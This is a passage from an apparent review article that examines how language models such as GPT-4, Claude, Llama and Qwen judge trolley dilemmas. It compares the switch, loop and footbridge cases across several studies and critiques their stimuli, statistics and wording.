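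The model consistently rejected pushing the man, even when the researchers changed the prompt. When they reversed the order of the answer options, it called the push permissible in only 7 of 1,030 runs. When they told it to answer as a person with randomly chosen characteristics, such as age, race, religion and education, it did so in none of 982 runs. Other answers from the same model were much less stable. Its answers identified it as strongly conservative in 99.6% of runs, but as strongly liberal in 99.3% when the options were reversed.

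Park and colleagues call this kind of uniformity the "correct answer" effect, because the model responded to a disputed question as if it had one right answer. They could not tell whether the effect came from the training text, later adjustments to the model or a filter on its inputs and outputs. They reversed the options only for questions with near-uniform answers, which excluded the switch case. The 36%, which determines the size of the gap, is therefore less certain than the zero. In each run, the model answered both trolley questions in one survey, so its answer to one may have influenced its answer to the other.

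### What "personal" meant

Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, tested text-davinci-003 and its predecessor, text-davinci-002, on a much wider set of 60 scenarios from a 2004 study by Greene's group. They ran each scenario 30 times per model. Some scenarios had no moral content. The rest were either impersonal, such as turning a runaway boxcar towards one person, or personal, such as pushing someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar. Both models endorsed the proposed act significantly more often in the impersonal scenarios than in the personal ones.

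Measured against the variation between runs, the difference was 2.23 standard deviations for text-davinci-002 and 12.11 for the newer text-davinci-003. The second figure is so large partly because runs of one model vary little, and we can't convert it into a gap in percentage points without knowing that variation. Still, the two results show that versions of GPT-3.5 could differ considerably. Garcia and colleagues suggest that newer models may have learned to give socially accepted answers, making their responses less varied.

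The study's 30 human participants probably also responded to the distinction, though less uniformly than the models. The study reports no such difference among them, which would be surprising after two decades of experiments, but it treated a result as significant only if chance would produce it less than once in a thousand times. The human difference was 0.69 standard deviations and passed the usual threshold of one in twenty.

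Garcia and colleagues define "personal" by responsibility, direct involvement and a sense of personal agency. None of these requires personal force, in which the agent's muscles act on the victim. One of their personal scenarios has a doctor sacrifice a patient to save five others. Some of the scenarios do involve force, including the footbridge case, so the comparison can't separate the effect of force from the effects of responsibility, emotional intensity and any other differences between the two groups. Psychologists had met the same problem with Greene's original sets of personal and impersonal dilemmas.

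### Several explanations for the same answers

Delphi and text-davinci-003 both rejected the push, so neither was only counting deaths, but neither rejected every act that kills. Their results do not show whether the preference for the switch came from harm as a means, personal force, contact or the word "push". None of these studies reported results for the loop case, or for a version with a pole or a trapdoor, which could have helped distinguish these explanations.

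These studies also used only one wording per case, which adds uncertainty. Park and colleagues changed the order of the answers and the character the model was asked to adopt, but not the story. Fraser and colleagues wrote that "only" one man would die on the side track, and left the word out of the footbridge case. This small difference might not matter to a human reader, but Delphi had changed its verdict on torturing a cat after an even smaller change in wording. Separating these explanations required several wordings of each case and designs that vary one factor at a time, which researchers began to use with language models in 2023.

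## Separating personal force from harm as a means, 2023 to 2024

Two overlapping teams at Stanford University tried to measure the influence of personal force, harm as a means and similar features one at a time. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers across stories that psychologists had already written. *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to write new stories to a fixed plan. Both teams tested the same version of GPT-4 but got different results for harm as a means.

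### Sixty-two stories and five features

For the moral half of MoCa, which also covers judgments about causes, Nie and colleagues copied out 62 dilemmas from four psychology papers. They took over the labels that the original researchers had given each story, which covered five features:

| Feature | One value | The other value |
|---|---|---|
| Causal role | The harm is a means | The harm is a side effect |
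| Personal force | The agent is directly involved in producing the harm | The agent is only indirectly involved, for example through a device |
| Evitability | The victim would otherwise have been unharmed | The victim would have come to harm anyway |
| Benefit | The agent gains from the act | Only other people gain |
| Point of intervention | The agent acts on the source of danger, such as the trolley | The agent acts on the people in danger |

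In one story, a teenager is about to set off a bomb that will kill him and everyone else in a building, and the agent can save the others by killing him first. The labels for this story are harm as a means, personal force and unavoidable harm. The harm counts as unavoidable because the explosion would have killed the teenager anyway.

"Personal force" has a wider meaning here than in the experiments with the pole and the trapdoor. The bomb story comes from Christensen, Flexas and colleagues (2014), in *Moral judgment reloaded*, who call a dilemma personal if the agent has to carry out the harm herself, and impersonal if she only starts a process that causes it. Using an instrument doesn't make a dilemma either personal or impersonal, and a personal dilemma doesn't require the agent's muscles to act on the victim. MoCa can therefore show whether a model judges a killing worse when the agent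 is directly involved, but not whether muscular force or contact is the reason.

Nie and colleagues collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each story from people in the United States and Britain. More than 60% of the answers were yes for 23 stories, and fewer than 40% were yes for 10. The researchers classed the other 29, which divided people more evenly, as ambiguous. They sorted the models' answers into the same three classes and counted how often the models' class for a story matched the human one.

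GPT-4 had the highest agreement with people, at 41.9%, and Delphi had 22.6%. A program that always answered "not sure" would have matched people on the 29 ambiguous stories, or 47%, which is higher than any model's score. Agreement can also rise while a model gets worse at telling the stories apart. When the researchers used software to search for a better prompt for text-davinci-002, the search produced "James is a consequentialist", which raised the model's agreement with people from 32.3% to 40.4%. With that prompt, a score for how well the model's answers separated the stories most people accepted from those most people rejected fell from 0.67 to 0.46, where guessing gives 0.5.

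### The average marginal component effect

To find out which features influenced the answers, Nie and colleagues used a statistic from survey research, the average marginal component effect. It is a difference between two averages:

effect of a feature = average yes probability in stories with it − average yes probability in stories without it

The result lies between −1 and 1, and zero means that the feature made no difference on average. In an invented example, a model is given eight stories and responds only to personal force. It outputs "yes" with probability 0.2 if a story involves personal force and 0.6 if it doesn't, whether the harm is a means or a side effect.

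| Invented stories | Number | Yes probability |
|---|---|---|
| Harm as a means, personal force | 3 | 0.2 |
| Harm as a means, no personal force | 1 | 0.6 |
| Side effect, personal force | 1 | 0.2 |
| Side effect, no personal force | 3 | 0.6 |

The four stories with personal force average 0.2 and the four without it average 0.6, so the estimated effect of personal force is −0.4, which is correct. The four stories with harm as a means average (3 × 0.2 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.3, and the four with harm as a side effect average (0.2 + 3 × 0.6) / 4 = 0.5. The estimated effect of harm as a means is therefore −0.2, although this model doesn't respond to it. This error arises because three of the four stories with harm as a means also involve personal force, compared with one of the four with harm as a side effect.

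The estimate is trustworthy only if the features vary independently. Researchers can ensure this by generating stories at random, but Nie and colleagues had to use existing ones. They argue that stories from papers with different aims should together have a roughly random mix of features, but concede that their choice of stories may have biased the estimates.

For older models such as text-davinci-003, the researchers took the yes probabilities directly from the probability the model gave each answer. The chat models did not provide these probabilities, so the researchers asked for ten answers to each of a few stories, and were surprised to get the same answer every time. After that they took one answer per story and counted a yes as 1, a no as 0 and "not sure" as 0.5. Each effect for a chat model is therefore based on at most 62 answers.

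### Personal force in two models, means in none

Only ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo) and GPT-4 shared the human tendency to judge an act less permissible if it involved personal force. No model showed a clear preference for harm as a side effect over harm as a means. Nie and colleagues plot the effect sizes with 95% intervals but don't tabulate them, and they treat any interval that includes zero as inconclusive.

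This is at odds with Garcia and colleagues' finding that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 preferred impersonal acts. Neither model shared the human tendency in MoCa. The choice of stories may explain the difference, since Garcia and colleagues used dilemmas from Greene's group. Another team later revised those dilemmas, and Christensen and colleagues report that every personal dilemma in that revision used harm as a means, compared with six of the twelve impersonal ones. If Greene's originals had a similar imbalance, a model could seem to respond to personal force when it was responding to something else the personal stories shared. Christensen and colleagues rewrote the dilemmas partly to separate personal force from harm as a means.

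Other features had clearer effects in MoCa. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude v1, an early Anthropic model, were the most likely to accept harming someone who would have come to harm anyway. People were more willing to accept an act that also saved the agent, but ChatGPT, GPT-4 and text-davinci-003 were more likely to accept acts that benefited only others. GPT-4 also seemed more likely to accept acting on the source of danger, though the interval for that effect included zero.

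No model preferred side effects, possibly because the models couldn't recognise them. Nie and colleagues gave some older models a few worked examples, then asked them to label the relevant passage of each story. For personal force, text-davinci-002 chose the right label 72.9% of the time, where always giving the same label would have scored 50%. For means and side effects, it was right 57.9% of the time. Always choosing the more common label would have scored 62.5%, so the model showed no sign of being able to make this distinction. It might still respond to the distinction when judging an act, as people do without being able to state it. GPT-4 did not take the labelling test.

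The researchers also asked four models to explain a sample of answers that differed from people's. On the moral stories, GPT-4 and ChatGPT each gave ten explanations without misstating the facts, while Claude v1 misstated them in two of ten. From the explanations without such errors, the researchers concluded that all three models seemed to follow fixed principles and choose the same course, usually the passive one, whatever the circumstances. They stress that the sample was small. But if a model refuses nearly every sacrifice, its answers can't differ much between harm as a means and harm as a side effect.

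### Dilemmas built from causal graphs

Fränken and colleagues avoided the problem of mismatched stories by generating several versions of each one. Their collection, OffTheRails, starts from causal graphs, which are diagrams with arrows running from causes to their effects. Two graphs express the difference between a means and a side effect:

- **Chain:** action → harm → good result
- **Common cause:** harm ← action → good result

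The causal diagram of the footbridge case is a chain, in which the action causes the harm and the harm causes the good result. In the switch case, the diversion is a common cause of both. These diagrams express Thomson's test, because removing the arrow from the action to the harm also removes the good result in the footbridge case but not in the switch case.

The researchers wrote a template with blanks for the agent, the action, the harm, the good result and other possible causes of the harm. GPT-4 filled in the blanks, and a program joined the pieces into finished stories. Each scenario has eight versions, one for every combination of three features: whether the harm is a means or a side effect, whether it is avoidable, and whether the agent causes it or fails to prevent it. The full collection has 50 scenarios, or 400 stories.

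In one scenario, an architect called Noor can renovate a city park. "As a means to improve some of the park's facilities", the story runs, the work requires taking a beloved recreational space away from residents for a while, which inconveniences and disappoints them. Three of the versions with harm as a means go as follows:

- **Avoidable harm, by acting.** If Noor does not renovate the park, the residents keep their space and nobody is disappointed. She renovates it.
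- **Unavoidable harm, by acting.** The city has ordered construction work, so the residents will lose the space whatever Noor does. She renovates the park.
- **Avoidable harm, by omission.** A colleague of Noor's has the chance to renovate the park. Noor could prevent it, and the residents would keep their space. She does not prevent it.

A fourth version combines omission with unavoidable harm, and the remaining four present the harm as a side effect. The researchers had wanted GPT-4 to write the means and side-effect structures together, but it could not reliably tell them apart. They therefore requested each structure separately and had people supervise that stage. As a result, a story's means and side-effect versions are less closely matched than its avoidable and unavoidable versions, which differ by little more than a clause.

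### Small effects in people, and the same direction in two models

Before comparing judgments, Fränken and colleagues checked that the stories were balanced. They asked 80 people to rate how good or bad each outcome was on a seven-point scale, using mild and severe versions of ten of the scenarios. Severe harms scored 1.42 points worse than mild ones, and very good outcomes scored 0.69 points better than mildly good ones. The ratings did not differ credibly between means and side-effect versions, so any later difference in judgment is unlikely to come from one set describing worse harm.

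The main experiment used only mild harms paired with mild benefits, because earlier work had suggested that severe harm can mask the effects of other factors. Each of 100 new participants judged 16 stories, rating how permissible the agent's conduct was and whether the agent intended the bad outcome. The table gives the difference between the average ratings, with the 95% interval in brackets.

| Comparison | Permissibility | Intention |
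|---|---|---|
| Means minus side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
| Avoidable minus unavoidable | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |
| Acting minus omitting | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) |

People judged harm as a means slightly less permissible than harm as a side effect, and more often thought the agent had intended it. Whether the harm was avoidable affected permissibility more than twice as much as whether it was a means or a side effect. The researchers had also predicted that people would judge acts more harshly than omissions, but people judged acts slightly more permissible, a difference the researchers do not count as an effect.

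Fränken and colleagues describe their effects as rather weak and suggest two reasons. The omission stories involve a second person, which may change how readers assign responsibility, since failing to stop a colleague is different from failing to divert a trolley. Readers of an avoidable version might also assume that someone else would renovate the park if Noor didn't, which would make the harm seem less avoidable than it is in the story.

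The team then gave the same ten scenarios to GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1, averaging 20 answers per prompt from GPT-4 and 5 from Claude. Both models rated conduct as less permissible when the harm was a means rather than a side effect, and when it was avoidable rather than unavoidable. Neither clearly distinguished acts from omissions. The researchers report the models' averages only in charts, so the models' effects can't be compared directly with the human figures in the table. Across the scenarios, both models' ratings correlated with people's, more strongly for permissibility than for intention.

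### Was Noor using anybody?

The wording of Noor's story makes this result difficult to interpret. The story explicitly describes something as a means, but the residents' disappointment does nothing to improve the park. If every resident had moved away the week before, Noor could have renovated it just as well. By Thomson's test, the disappointment is therefore a side effect, even though closing the space may be a necessary step in the work.

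The story's label thus conflicts with its events. A model could have given a lower rating because it traced the causes and found that the good result depended on the harm. It could also have done so because the phrase "as a means to", or the statement that the work "requires" the deprivation, made the conduct sound more calculating. In ordinary writing, such phrases often accompany criticism of people who exploit others, so a model could have learned the association without learning the distinction. The human ratings could also reflect either the causes or the wording.

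Fränken and colleagues' trouble with GPT-4 as a writer fits the second explanation. GPT-4 could not keep means and side effects apart when writing the stories, yet its ratings of the finished versions followed their labels. This is not conclusive, because recognising a pattern can be easier than producing one. GPT-4 also had to write two contrasting structures in one answer, but it judged the finished stories one at a time.

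A simple check would be to delete "as a means to" from each story. If the difference in ratings vanished, the phrase would have caused it. A stricter check would keep the phrase in both versions and change only whether the harm contributes to the good result.

### Side effects that models call intentional

The intention ratings in OffTheRails are weak evidence that models track the doctrine of double effect, which implies that they should seldom describe a side effect as intended. The ratings seem to fit that prediction, but the models often gave either a neutral rating or the lowest one available, and answers that vary so little reveal little about how a model separates means from side effects.

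Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, got a very different result with a well-known story by the philosopher Joshua Knobe. A company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. A second version replaces "harm" with "help" throughout.

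In both versions, the effect on the environment is a side effect, since it doesn't contribute to the profits. In Knobe's 2003 experiment, 82% of people said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, but only 23% said he helped it intentionally. People's use of "intentionally" evidently depends on whether the outcome is bad as well as on what the agent was trying to achieve.

Almeida and colleagues asked four models for 100 responses each. In every valid response, GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Google's Gemini Pro classified the chairman's harm to the environment as intentional and his help to it as not intentional. Meta's Llama 2 showed the same pattern less strongly. The difference between the harm and help cases was 59 percentage points among people and 100 points in the first three models. The researchers connect this with the "correct answer" effect that Park and colleagues described.

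Claude 2.1 was tested in both studies. It rated many of the agents in OffTheRails at the bottom or middle of the scale, but always called the chairman's harm intentional. This could be because the chairman announces his indifference, or because each model had to say how much blame or praise he deserved before answering the question about intention. The difference between the questions may also matter, since someone can do a thing intentionally, in the sense of knowingly, without intending it as a goal. For example, a driver knowingly wears down her tyres on the way to work, but that isn't her goal.

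Almeida and colleagues ran eight studies, but none compares harm as a means with harm as a side effect, so they don't settle which Stanford result is right. They do show that whether a model calls a harm intentional is poor evidence of whether it has identified that harm as a means. A model could call the death on the side track intentional because the death is bad, and still judge diverting the trolley acceptable because it saves five people.

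### Why the two studies disagree

Both teams used the 13 June 2023 version of GPT-4, so their disagreement about that model must come from the stories or the way they measured the answers. Their disagreement about Claude might come from the version, since Nie and colleagues tested Claude v1 and Fränken and colleagues tested Claude 2.1.

Mismatched stories are an obvious suspect. The 46 dilemmas of Christensen and colleagues, one of MoCa's sources, show how the features can become entangled even in a carefully prepared set:

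| Feature | 28 dilemmas with harm as a means | 18 dilemmas with harm as a side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 16 (57%) | 7 (39%) |
| Only others benefit | 16 (57%) | 8 (44%) |
| Victim would have died anyway | 14 (50%) | 8 (44%) |

As in the invented example, harm as a means more often comes with personal force. Since GPT-4 judged personal force less permissible, this imbalance would make it seem to object to harm as a means, which is the opposite of what needs explaining. The other two imbalances would make it seem more accepting of harm as a means, because GPT-4 was more willing to accept acts that benefited only others and harms that would have happened anyway. If all three features changed its answers by the same amount, the imbalances in this set would cancel out exactly. They could hide an objection to harm as a means only if benefit and evitability affected GPT-4's answers considerably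 more than personal force did. The mix in MoCa's 62 stories may differ, but confounding doesn't look like a sufficient explanation.

A more serious problem is that MoCa compares stories with different plots. Christensen and colleagues wrote each dilemma in a personal and an impersonal version with nearly the same opening sentences, but they did not write matched versions for harm as a means and harm as a side effect. In *Burning Building*, the agent uses a victim's body to break through burning debris. In *Iceberg*, the agent opens an emergency hatch to let oxygen into the upper part of a boat, and the hatch falls on someone's head. A model might prefer the second act for many reasons besides causal role. The number of people saved also ranges from a handful to thousands across the dilemmas. These differences make it harder to detect the effect of any one feature, especially causal role.

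MoCa would have had trouble detecting a modest effect even with better stories. Suppose a chat model says yes to half of the 62 stories, and half of the stories involve harm as a means. With one answer per story, the 95% interval around the difference in approval between the two kinds of story would extend about 25 percentage points in each direction. In Hauser and colleagues' comparison of Ned and Oscar, people's approval differed by only 16 points, so a model with the same preference as people could easily have produced an inconclusive result. Nie and colleagues' finding that no model had a clear preference for side effects is therefore compatible with some models having a real but smaller one. Their result for personal force also needs some caution, because with five features and many models, a few matches with people could occur by chance.

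OffTheRails was better able to detect small differences because it used ratings, which can show a slight reluctance that a yes-or-no answer hides, and averaged 20 of GPT-4's ratings for each story. Human participants also gave 20 ratings per story, and even then the difference between means and side effects was only 0.09.

The severity of the harm could matter independently of the method. All of Christensen and colleagues' dilemmas involve killing, whereas Noor's residents temporarily lose the use of a park. If a model rates any killing as very wrong, that may settle its answer regardless of whether the death is a means or a side effect. Inconvenience and disappointment raise no such strong objection, so smaller considerations can affect the answer. The researchers left severe harms out of the main experiment for this reason, and their result may therefore not extend to the footbridge, where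 a man is killed. Severity cannot be the whole explanation, since Christensen and colleagues found that people's judgments of killing did depend on whether the harm was a means.

The remaining possible explanation, the wording, is the hardest to dismiss. OffTheRails explicitly labels harms as means, and in Noor's case the label is wrong. In a trolley story, the reader has to work out from the events whether the man's body is needed. The two studies may therefore not contradict each other. GPT-4 could lower its rating when a text describes a harm as part of a plan, yet fail to infer this from a story that doesn't mention it. MoCa's labelling test suggests the same about text-davinci-002, but not about GPT-4.

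Together, the studies give only weak evidence that 2023 models judged killing as a means worse than killing as a side effect. The evidence on personal force is somewhat better for GPT-4 and ChatGPT, if "personal force" means direct involvement. Neither study tests the combination of personal force and using the victim as a means, which mattered most in the human experiments. MoCa's estimator averages over the other features, so it would dilute an effect that appeared only when two features coincided. OffTheRails does not vary personal force. Both studies would therefore miss a model's objection to shoving a man into the trolley's path if the model did not also object to shoving people or using them as a means in general.

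## Adding the loop case: comparisons with human data in 2025

The two Stanford studies tested whether using harm as a means affects judgments, but their stories had very different plots. The loop case allows a cleaner comparison. It is almost the same as the switch case and adds no push, but the harm becomes a means of saving the others.

If a model's answers depend on whether harm is used as a means, its rate of yes answers should fall from the switch case to the loop case. If they depend only on whether the man is pushed, the rate should stay level from switch to loop and fall at the footbridge. If they depend on both, the rate should fall at each step.

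If approval drops only in the footbridge case, the comparison can't rule out an objection to the combination of pushing someone and using him as a means, which mattered most in Greene and colleagues' experiments.

### Human answers from six countries

The largest set of human answers to the switch, loop and footbridge cases comes from the Moral Machine, a website best known for dilemmas about driverless cars. In its "Classic" mode, Awad and colleagues showed visitors the three cases in random order. Each case had two pictures and a short text, and visitors chose what "the man in blue" should do. In the text for the loop case, the runaway boxcar hits the one person and grinds to a halt, so readers don't have to infer that his body saves the five.

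The yes rate fell slightly from switch to loop. It fell more from loop to footbridge, by an amount that varied more between countries. Awad and colleagues note that the earlier Many Labs 2 project had found a statistically significant fall from switch to loop in only 11 of 19 countries, with about 150 people per case in a typical country among those 11. A test of a model could therefore easily miss a difference between switch and loop as small as the human one unless it collected several hundred answers per case.

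*Revisiting the Trolley Problem for AI* (Hatemo, Weickhardt and colleagues, 2025) compared three language models with these data. About 68,000 people had answered each case, but the comparison covers only the United States, Brazil, France, Germany, Russia and Spain. The samples for these countries ranged from 1,492 people in Spain to 13,056 in the United States, and more than two-thirds of the respondents were men.

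### Three small models answering as Americans, Brazilians and others

The models were Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B from the French company Mistral, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B. All three are small, with seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers set during training). The prompt told the model to take on the identity of a person of a given age, nationality and gender, "with all the typical stereotypes of this persona". Combining 71 ages, six nationalities and two genders gave 852 personas. The model reasoned in character before deciding whether to intervene, and another language model read the answer and recorded the decision.

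Hatemo and colleagues report the difference between each model's yes rate and the human rate, but not the model's rate itself. The table gives the model's rate for all 18 pairs of model and nationality, calculated by adding the difference to the human rate. In the switch case, for example, 86.3% of Americans diverted the trolley, and the rate for Ministral's American personas was 8.4 points higher, which gives 94.7%. Each cell lists the yes rates for switch / loop / footbridge, in per cent.

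| Nationality | People | Ministral 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 86.3 / 79.4 / 55.2 | 94.7 / 96.1 / 60.8 | 92.7 / 98.6 / 58.9 | 80.0 / 91.2 / 27.0 |
| Brazilian | 84.3 / 73.1 / 53.8 | 90.7 / 91.4 / 91.2 | 96.5 / 76.1 / 50.0 | 21.3 / 83.6 / 28.3 |
| French | 90.5 / 81.3 / 46.3 | 63.5 / 75.4 / 28.7 | 100.0 / 81.5 / 81.4 | 20.0 / 63.3 / 17.1 |
| German | 85.0 / 78.2 / 46.0 | 82.7 / 90.6 / 68.1 | 68.0 / 83.4 / 48.3 | 62.0 / 80.4 / 66.9 |
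| Russian | 81.0 / 76.3 / 42.6 | 98.0 / 95.3 / 73.7 | 91.7 / 92.8 / 57.4 | 69.4 / 84.4 / 46.8 |
| Spanish | 86.2 / 80.0 / 46.3 | 80.0 / 87.3 / 78.3 | 84.8 / 73.3 / 34.6 | 31.3 / 62.5 / 26.9 |

As a check, the average of the three rates in each cell is within 2.5 points of the combined figure the researchers report for that model and nationality.

In every country, people's yes rates fall by 5 to 11 points from the switch case to the loop case, and by another 19 to 35 points from the loop to the footbridge. The models' yes rates are also lower for the footbridge than for the loop in all 18 pairs, though by only 0.1 or 0.2 points in two of them, and lower for the footbridge than for the switch in 15. But in 14 of the 18 pairs, the models' yes rate is higher for the loop than for the switch.

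This counts against the idea that these models judge harm to be worse whenever it is used as a means. The results fit better if the models judge pushing to be worse, or pushing someone as a means. But neither explains why a model would be more likely to favor diverting the trolley when the victim's body has to stop it. If only pushing mattered, the rates in the switch and loop cases would be equal, so something else must have raised the loop figures or lowered the switch figures.

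### Why the loop might come out ahead of the switch

The 14 reversals come from only three models, so they are not 14 independent pieces of evidence, and the models differ a great deal. Averaged over the six nationalities, the yes rate from switch to loop rises by 30 points for Qwen and 4 for Ministral, and falls by about 5 for Llama. Llama's averages of 89% for switch, 84% for loop and 55% for footbridge are quite close to the human averages of 86%, 78% and 48%, but its yes rate still rises from switch to loop for three of the six nationalities.

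Chance explains some of the smaller reversals. Each nationality has 142 personas. If each persona answered once, sampling alone could move a rate near 90% by about five points in either direction, and a rate near 50% by about eight. The rates for Ministral's American and Brazilian personas and Llama's Russian personas differ by less than two points between the switch and loop cases, which is not evidence of a preference.

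Qwen's French, Brazilian and Spanish personas diverted the trolley in 20% to 31% of switch cases, while its American, German and Russian personas did so in 62% to 80%. Chance cannot explain this difference. Nor can a general reluctance to kill, because the same French, Brazilian and Spanish personas diverted the trolley in 63% to 84% of loop cases. A national stereotype is not a convincing explanation either, because French people said yes to the switch more often than people from the other five countries.

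The translations are a more likely cause. Native speakers had prepared the prompts in six languages, so nationality and language apparently changed together. The three low figures all came from prompts in Romance languages. Qwen may have misinterpreted a phrase in the French, Portuguese and Spanish switch prompts, or the model acting as judge may have misinterpreted Qwen's answers. Poor command of these languages seems less likely. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) tested 19 models in more than 100 languages on dilemmas modelled on those of the Moral Machine, and found no significant inequality between languages in how well the models' answers matched people's.

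In the American row, which avoids the problem of translation, all three models answered yes more often in the loop case than in the switch case, by 1.4 points for Ministral, 5.9 for Llama and 11.2 for Qwen. They answered yes much less often in the footbridge case. This is probably the most informative row, but it depends on one English wording per case. The switch prompt states the consequences of each choice, including that leaving the lever alone would "spare the individual on the alternate track". If the loop prompt lacks such a reminder, its yes rate could be higher for reasons unrelated to means and side effects. Hatemo and colleagues print an English prompt only for the switch case, so the loop wording can't be checked from the paper.

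The French text printed as an example of the switch prompt is actually the footbridge case, but the models were probably given the correct text. If they had been given the wrong one, their French rates for the two cases should be nearly the same. Qwen's are, at 20.0% and 17.1%, but Llama's differ by 19 points and Ministral's by 35.

### What the personas and averages hide

Visitors to the Moral Machine said what the man in blue *should* do, whereas the models described how a stereotyped person *would* react. A model could therefore judge the push wrong and still predict that a young Russian man would do it. The personas' gender affected the answers. Over the three cases combined, Ministral's male Russian personas intervened in 95.9% of answers and its female Russian personas in 80.9%, although among real Russians, women intervened slightly more often than men.

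The automated judge adds another source of error. Hatemo and colleagues acknowledge that it may have misclassified ambiguous answers, and although they combined it with human oversight, they give no error rate. They also do not report refusals separately. If a model refused to decide more often in one case than in another, the gap between the cases would change even if the model's verdicts did not.

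Their main comparison also obscures what the models respond to. They compare each model's rate of intervening with the human rate, and describe Ministral as intervening too often, Qwen too rarely and Llama in between. By this measure, Qwen answering as a German is one of the best matches, since its average over the three cases is 0.6 points below the human average. Yet Germans accepted diverting the trolley far more often than pushing the man (85.0% against 46.0%), while Qwen's German personas accepted the push slightly more often than the switch (66.9% against 62.0%). The averages are close because Qwen's errors in the switch and footbridge cases nearly cancel out.

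### Larger models at the lever and on the footbridge

Studies of more capable models in this period mostly compared the switch with the push and left out the loop. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025), in *Human Realignment*, came closest to including all three cases. They gave 41 moral dilemmas to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, and counted abstentions as decisions not to intervene.

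With no instruction about which moral principle to follow, GPT-4 always diverted the trolley in the switch case. GPT-3.5 diverted it in about 61% of answers, a figure calculated from the pooled results. In the footbridge case, GPT-3.5 abstained in 75% of answers, chose inaction in 24% and pushed the man in 1%, about 60 percentage points below its rate of diverting the trolley. Abstentions do not explain this gap, because excluding them widens it, with GPT-3.5 diverting the trolley in roughly 75% of the remaining answers and pushing the man in 4%.

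GPT-4's footbridge figure is less certain. Engel and colleagues write that it abstained in 49.7% of answers and refrained from intervening in 44.0%, which would mean it pushed in only 6%. This does not fit the 21.0% push rate they report for the three models together. They had 300 footbridge answers from GPT-3.5, 175 from GPT-4 and 25 from o3-mini, so 21.0% means 105 pushes. GPT-3.5 and o3-mini account for at most 28 of these. The remaining 77 are exactly 44.0% of GPT-4's answers, which suggests that the 44.0% were pushes and the description is wrong. GPT-4's gap would then be 56 points instead of 94, but on either figure it judged the push much worse than the switch.

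o3-mini showed little or no gap between the trolley and footbridge cases. It almost always diverted the trolley, and it refused to push the man only when told to treat human dignity as an absolute limit.

These footbridge results are harder to interpret because the researchers added a lever to the stories that had none, so that every dilemma would offer the same kind of choice. The footbridge story, about a man called Frank, ends with "If you pull the lever, Frank will shove the man". The model therefore decides whether to make someone else push, and uses no force itself. GPT-4's lower yes rate could still be a response to Frank's shove, or to the use of the man's body. In a story about a surgeon who could kill one patient to save five, the added sentence reverses the choice, because pulling the lever makes the surgeon do nothing. GPT-4 almost always chose to pull the lever there. The researchers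 interpret this as a willingness to sacrifice the patient, but taken literally, pulling the lever spares her.

The human benchmark is also weak here, because the figure for Frank's story comes from two people, both of whom rejected the push. Ian's story, in the same collection, is a better comparison. Ian can throw a man in front of a train, and 10% of 59 people accepted this. The collection also includes two loop stories. In Ned's, the man's body stops the train, and 48% of people accepted the diversion. In Oscar's, a heavy object behind the man stops it, and 62% accepted. Engel and colleagues plot the models' answers to Ned and Oscar on a chart with the other dilemmas but don't state the rates or discuss them, so the study adds little about the loop case.

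The difference between lever and push also appears in newer chatbots. Researchers questioned eight of them, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about both cases. Seven endorsed pulling the lever, and Mistral's chatbot declined to choose. Six of the seven rejected the push. Only Gemini accepted it, on the grounds that the numbers were the same.

The six gave different reasons for changing their answer. Claude objected that the push uses a person as an instrument, which is the objection to harm as a means. GPT-5 and Perplexity cited intentional killing, DeepSeek cited direct killing, and Grok compared the push to murder. Meta AI said that one should not actively kill, which would equally rule out pulling the lever, which it had just endorsed. People are poor at identifying what drives their own verdicts, so the reasons models give also need independent support before they can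 count as explanations. The comparison did not include the loop case, which would have been an obvious test of Claude's reason. If using a person as an instrument is what matters, Claude should also refuse to divert the trolley in the loop. The comparison also did not sample each model repeatedly, so the six-to-one split over the push shows how the chatbots differ from one another but not how consistently each gives the same verdict.

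Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, offered the push, the switch and inaction as options in a single dilemma. ChatGPT 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both chose the switch. Among Iranian students asked the same question in an earlier study, 39% preferred to do nothing, 34% chose the switch and 27% the push. When the push was the only way to save the five, both models refused, while 36% of a separate group of 610 Iranians accepted it. The models again agreed with the more common human answer to the push. Their choice of the switch in the three-way version shows that they didn't reject every act that kills, but it doesn't show why they rejected the push.

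### Why driving dilemmas cannot show the gap

Far more studies test models on the Moral Machine's main dilemmas, in which a driverless car cannot avoid an accident and must either swerve or stay on course. In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models*, bin Ahmad and Takemoto (2024) gave each of 52 models between 5,000 and 50,000 of these scenarios. Nine factors vary at random, including the victims' age, gender, species and number, and whether they are crossing legally.

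The researchers measured each factor's influence with the average marginal component effect, a statistic Nie and colleagues had used for MoCa. An effect of 0.6 for the number of lives corresponds to saving the larger group in about 80% of choices and the smaller in 20%.

The number of lives has an effect of about 0.6 to 0.7 on people's choices. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto found effects above 0.9 for GPT-4, above 0.8 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and close to 1.0 for OpenAI's o1-mini. Many of the more capable models thus favoured saving more lives at least as strongly as people do. Some smaller models favoured saving fewer lives, with effects of −0.4 for the two smallest Gemma 2 models and −0.3 for Llama 3.1 8B.

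Such results cannot show whether a model judges pushing a man off a footbridge worse than diverting a trolley. Nobody in the driving dilemmas pushes anyone, and nobody's body stops the car. If the victims vanished just before the car reached them, the other group would be just as safe, so by Thomson's test every death is a side effect. Every scenario therefore resembles the switch case. One of the nine factors, whether the car must swerve or can stay on course to spare a group, bears on omission bias, but none varies personal force, contact or harm as a means.

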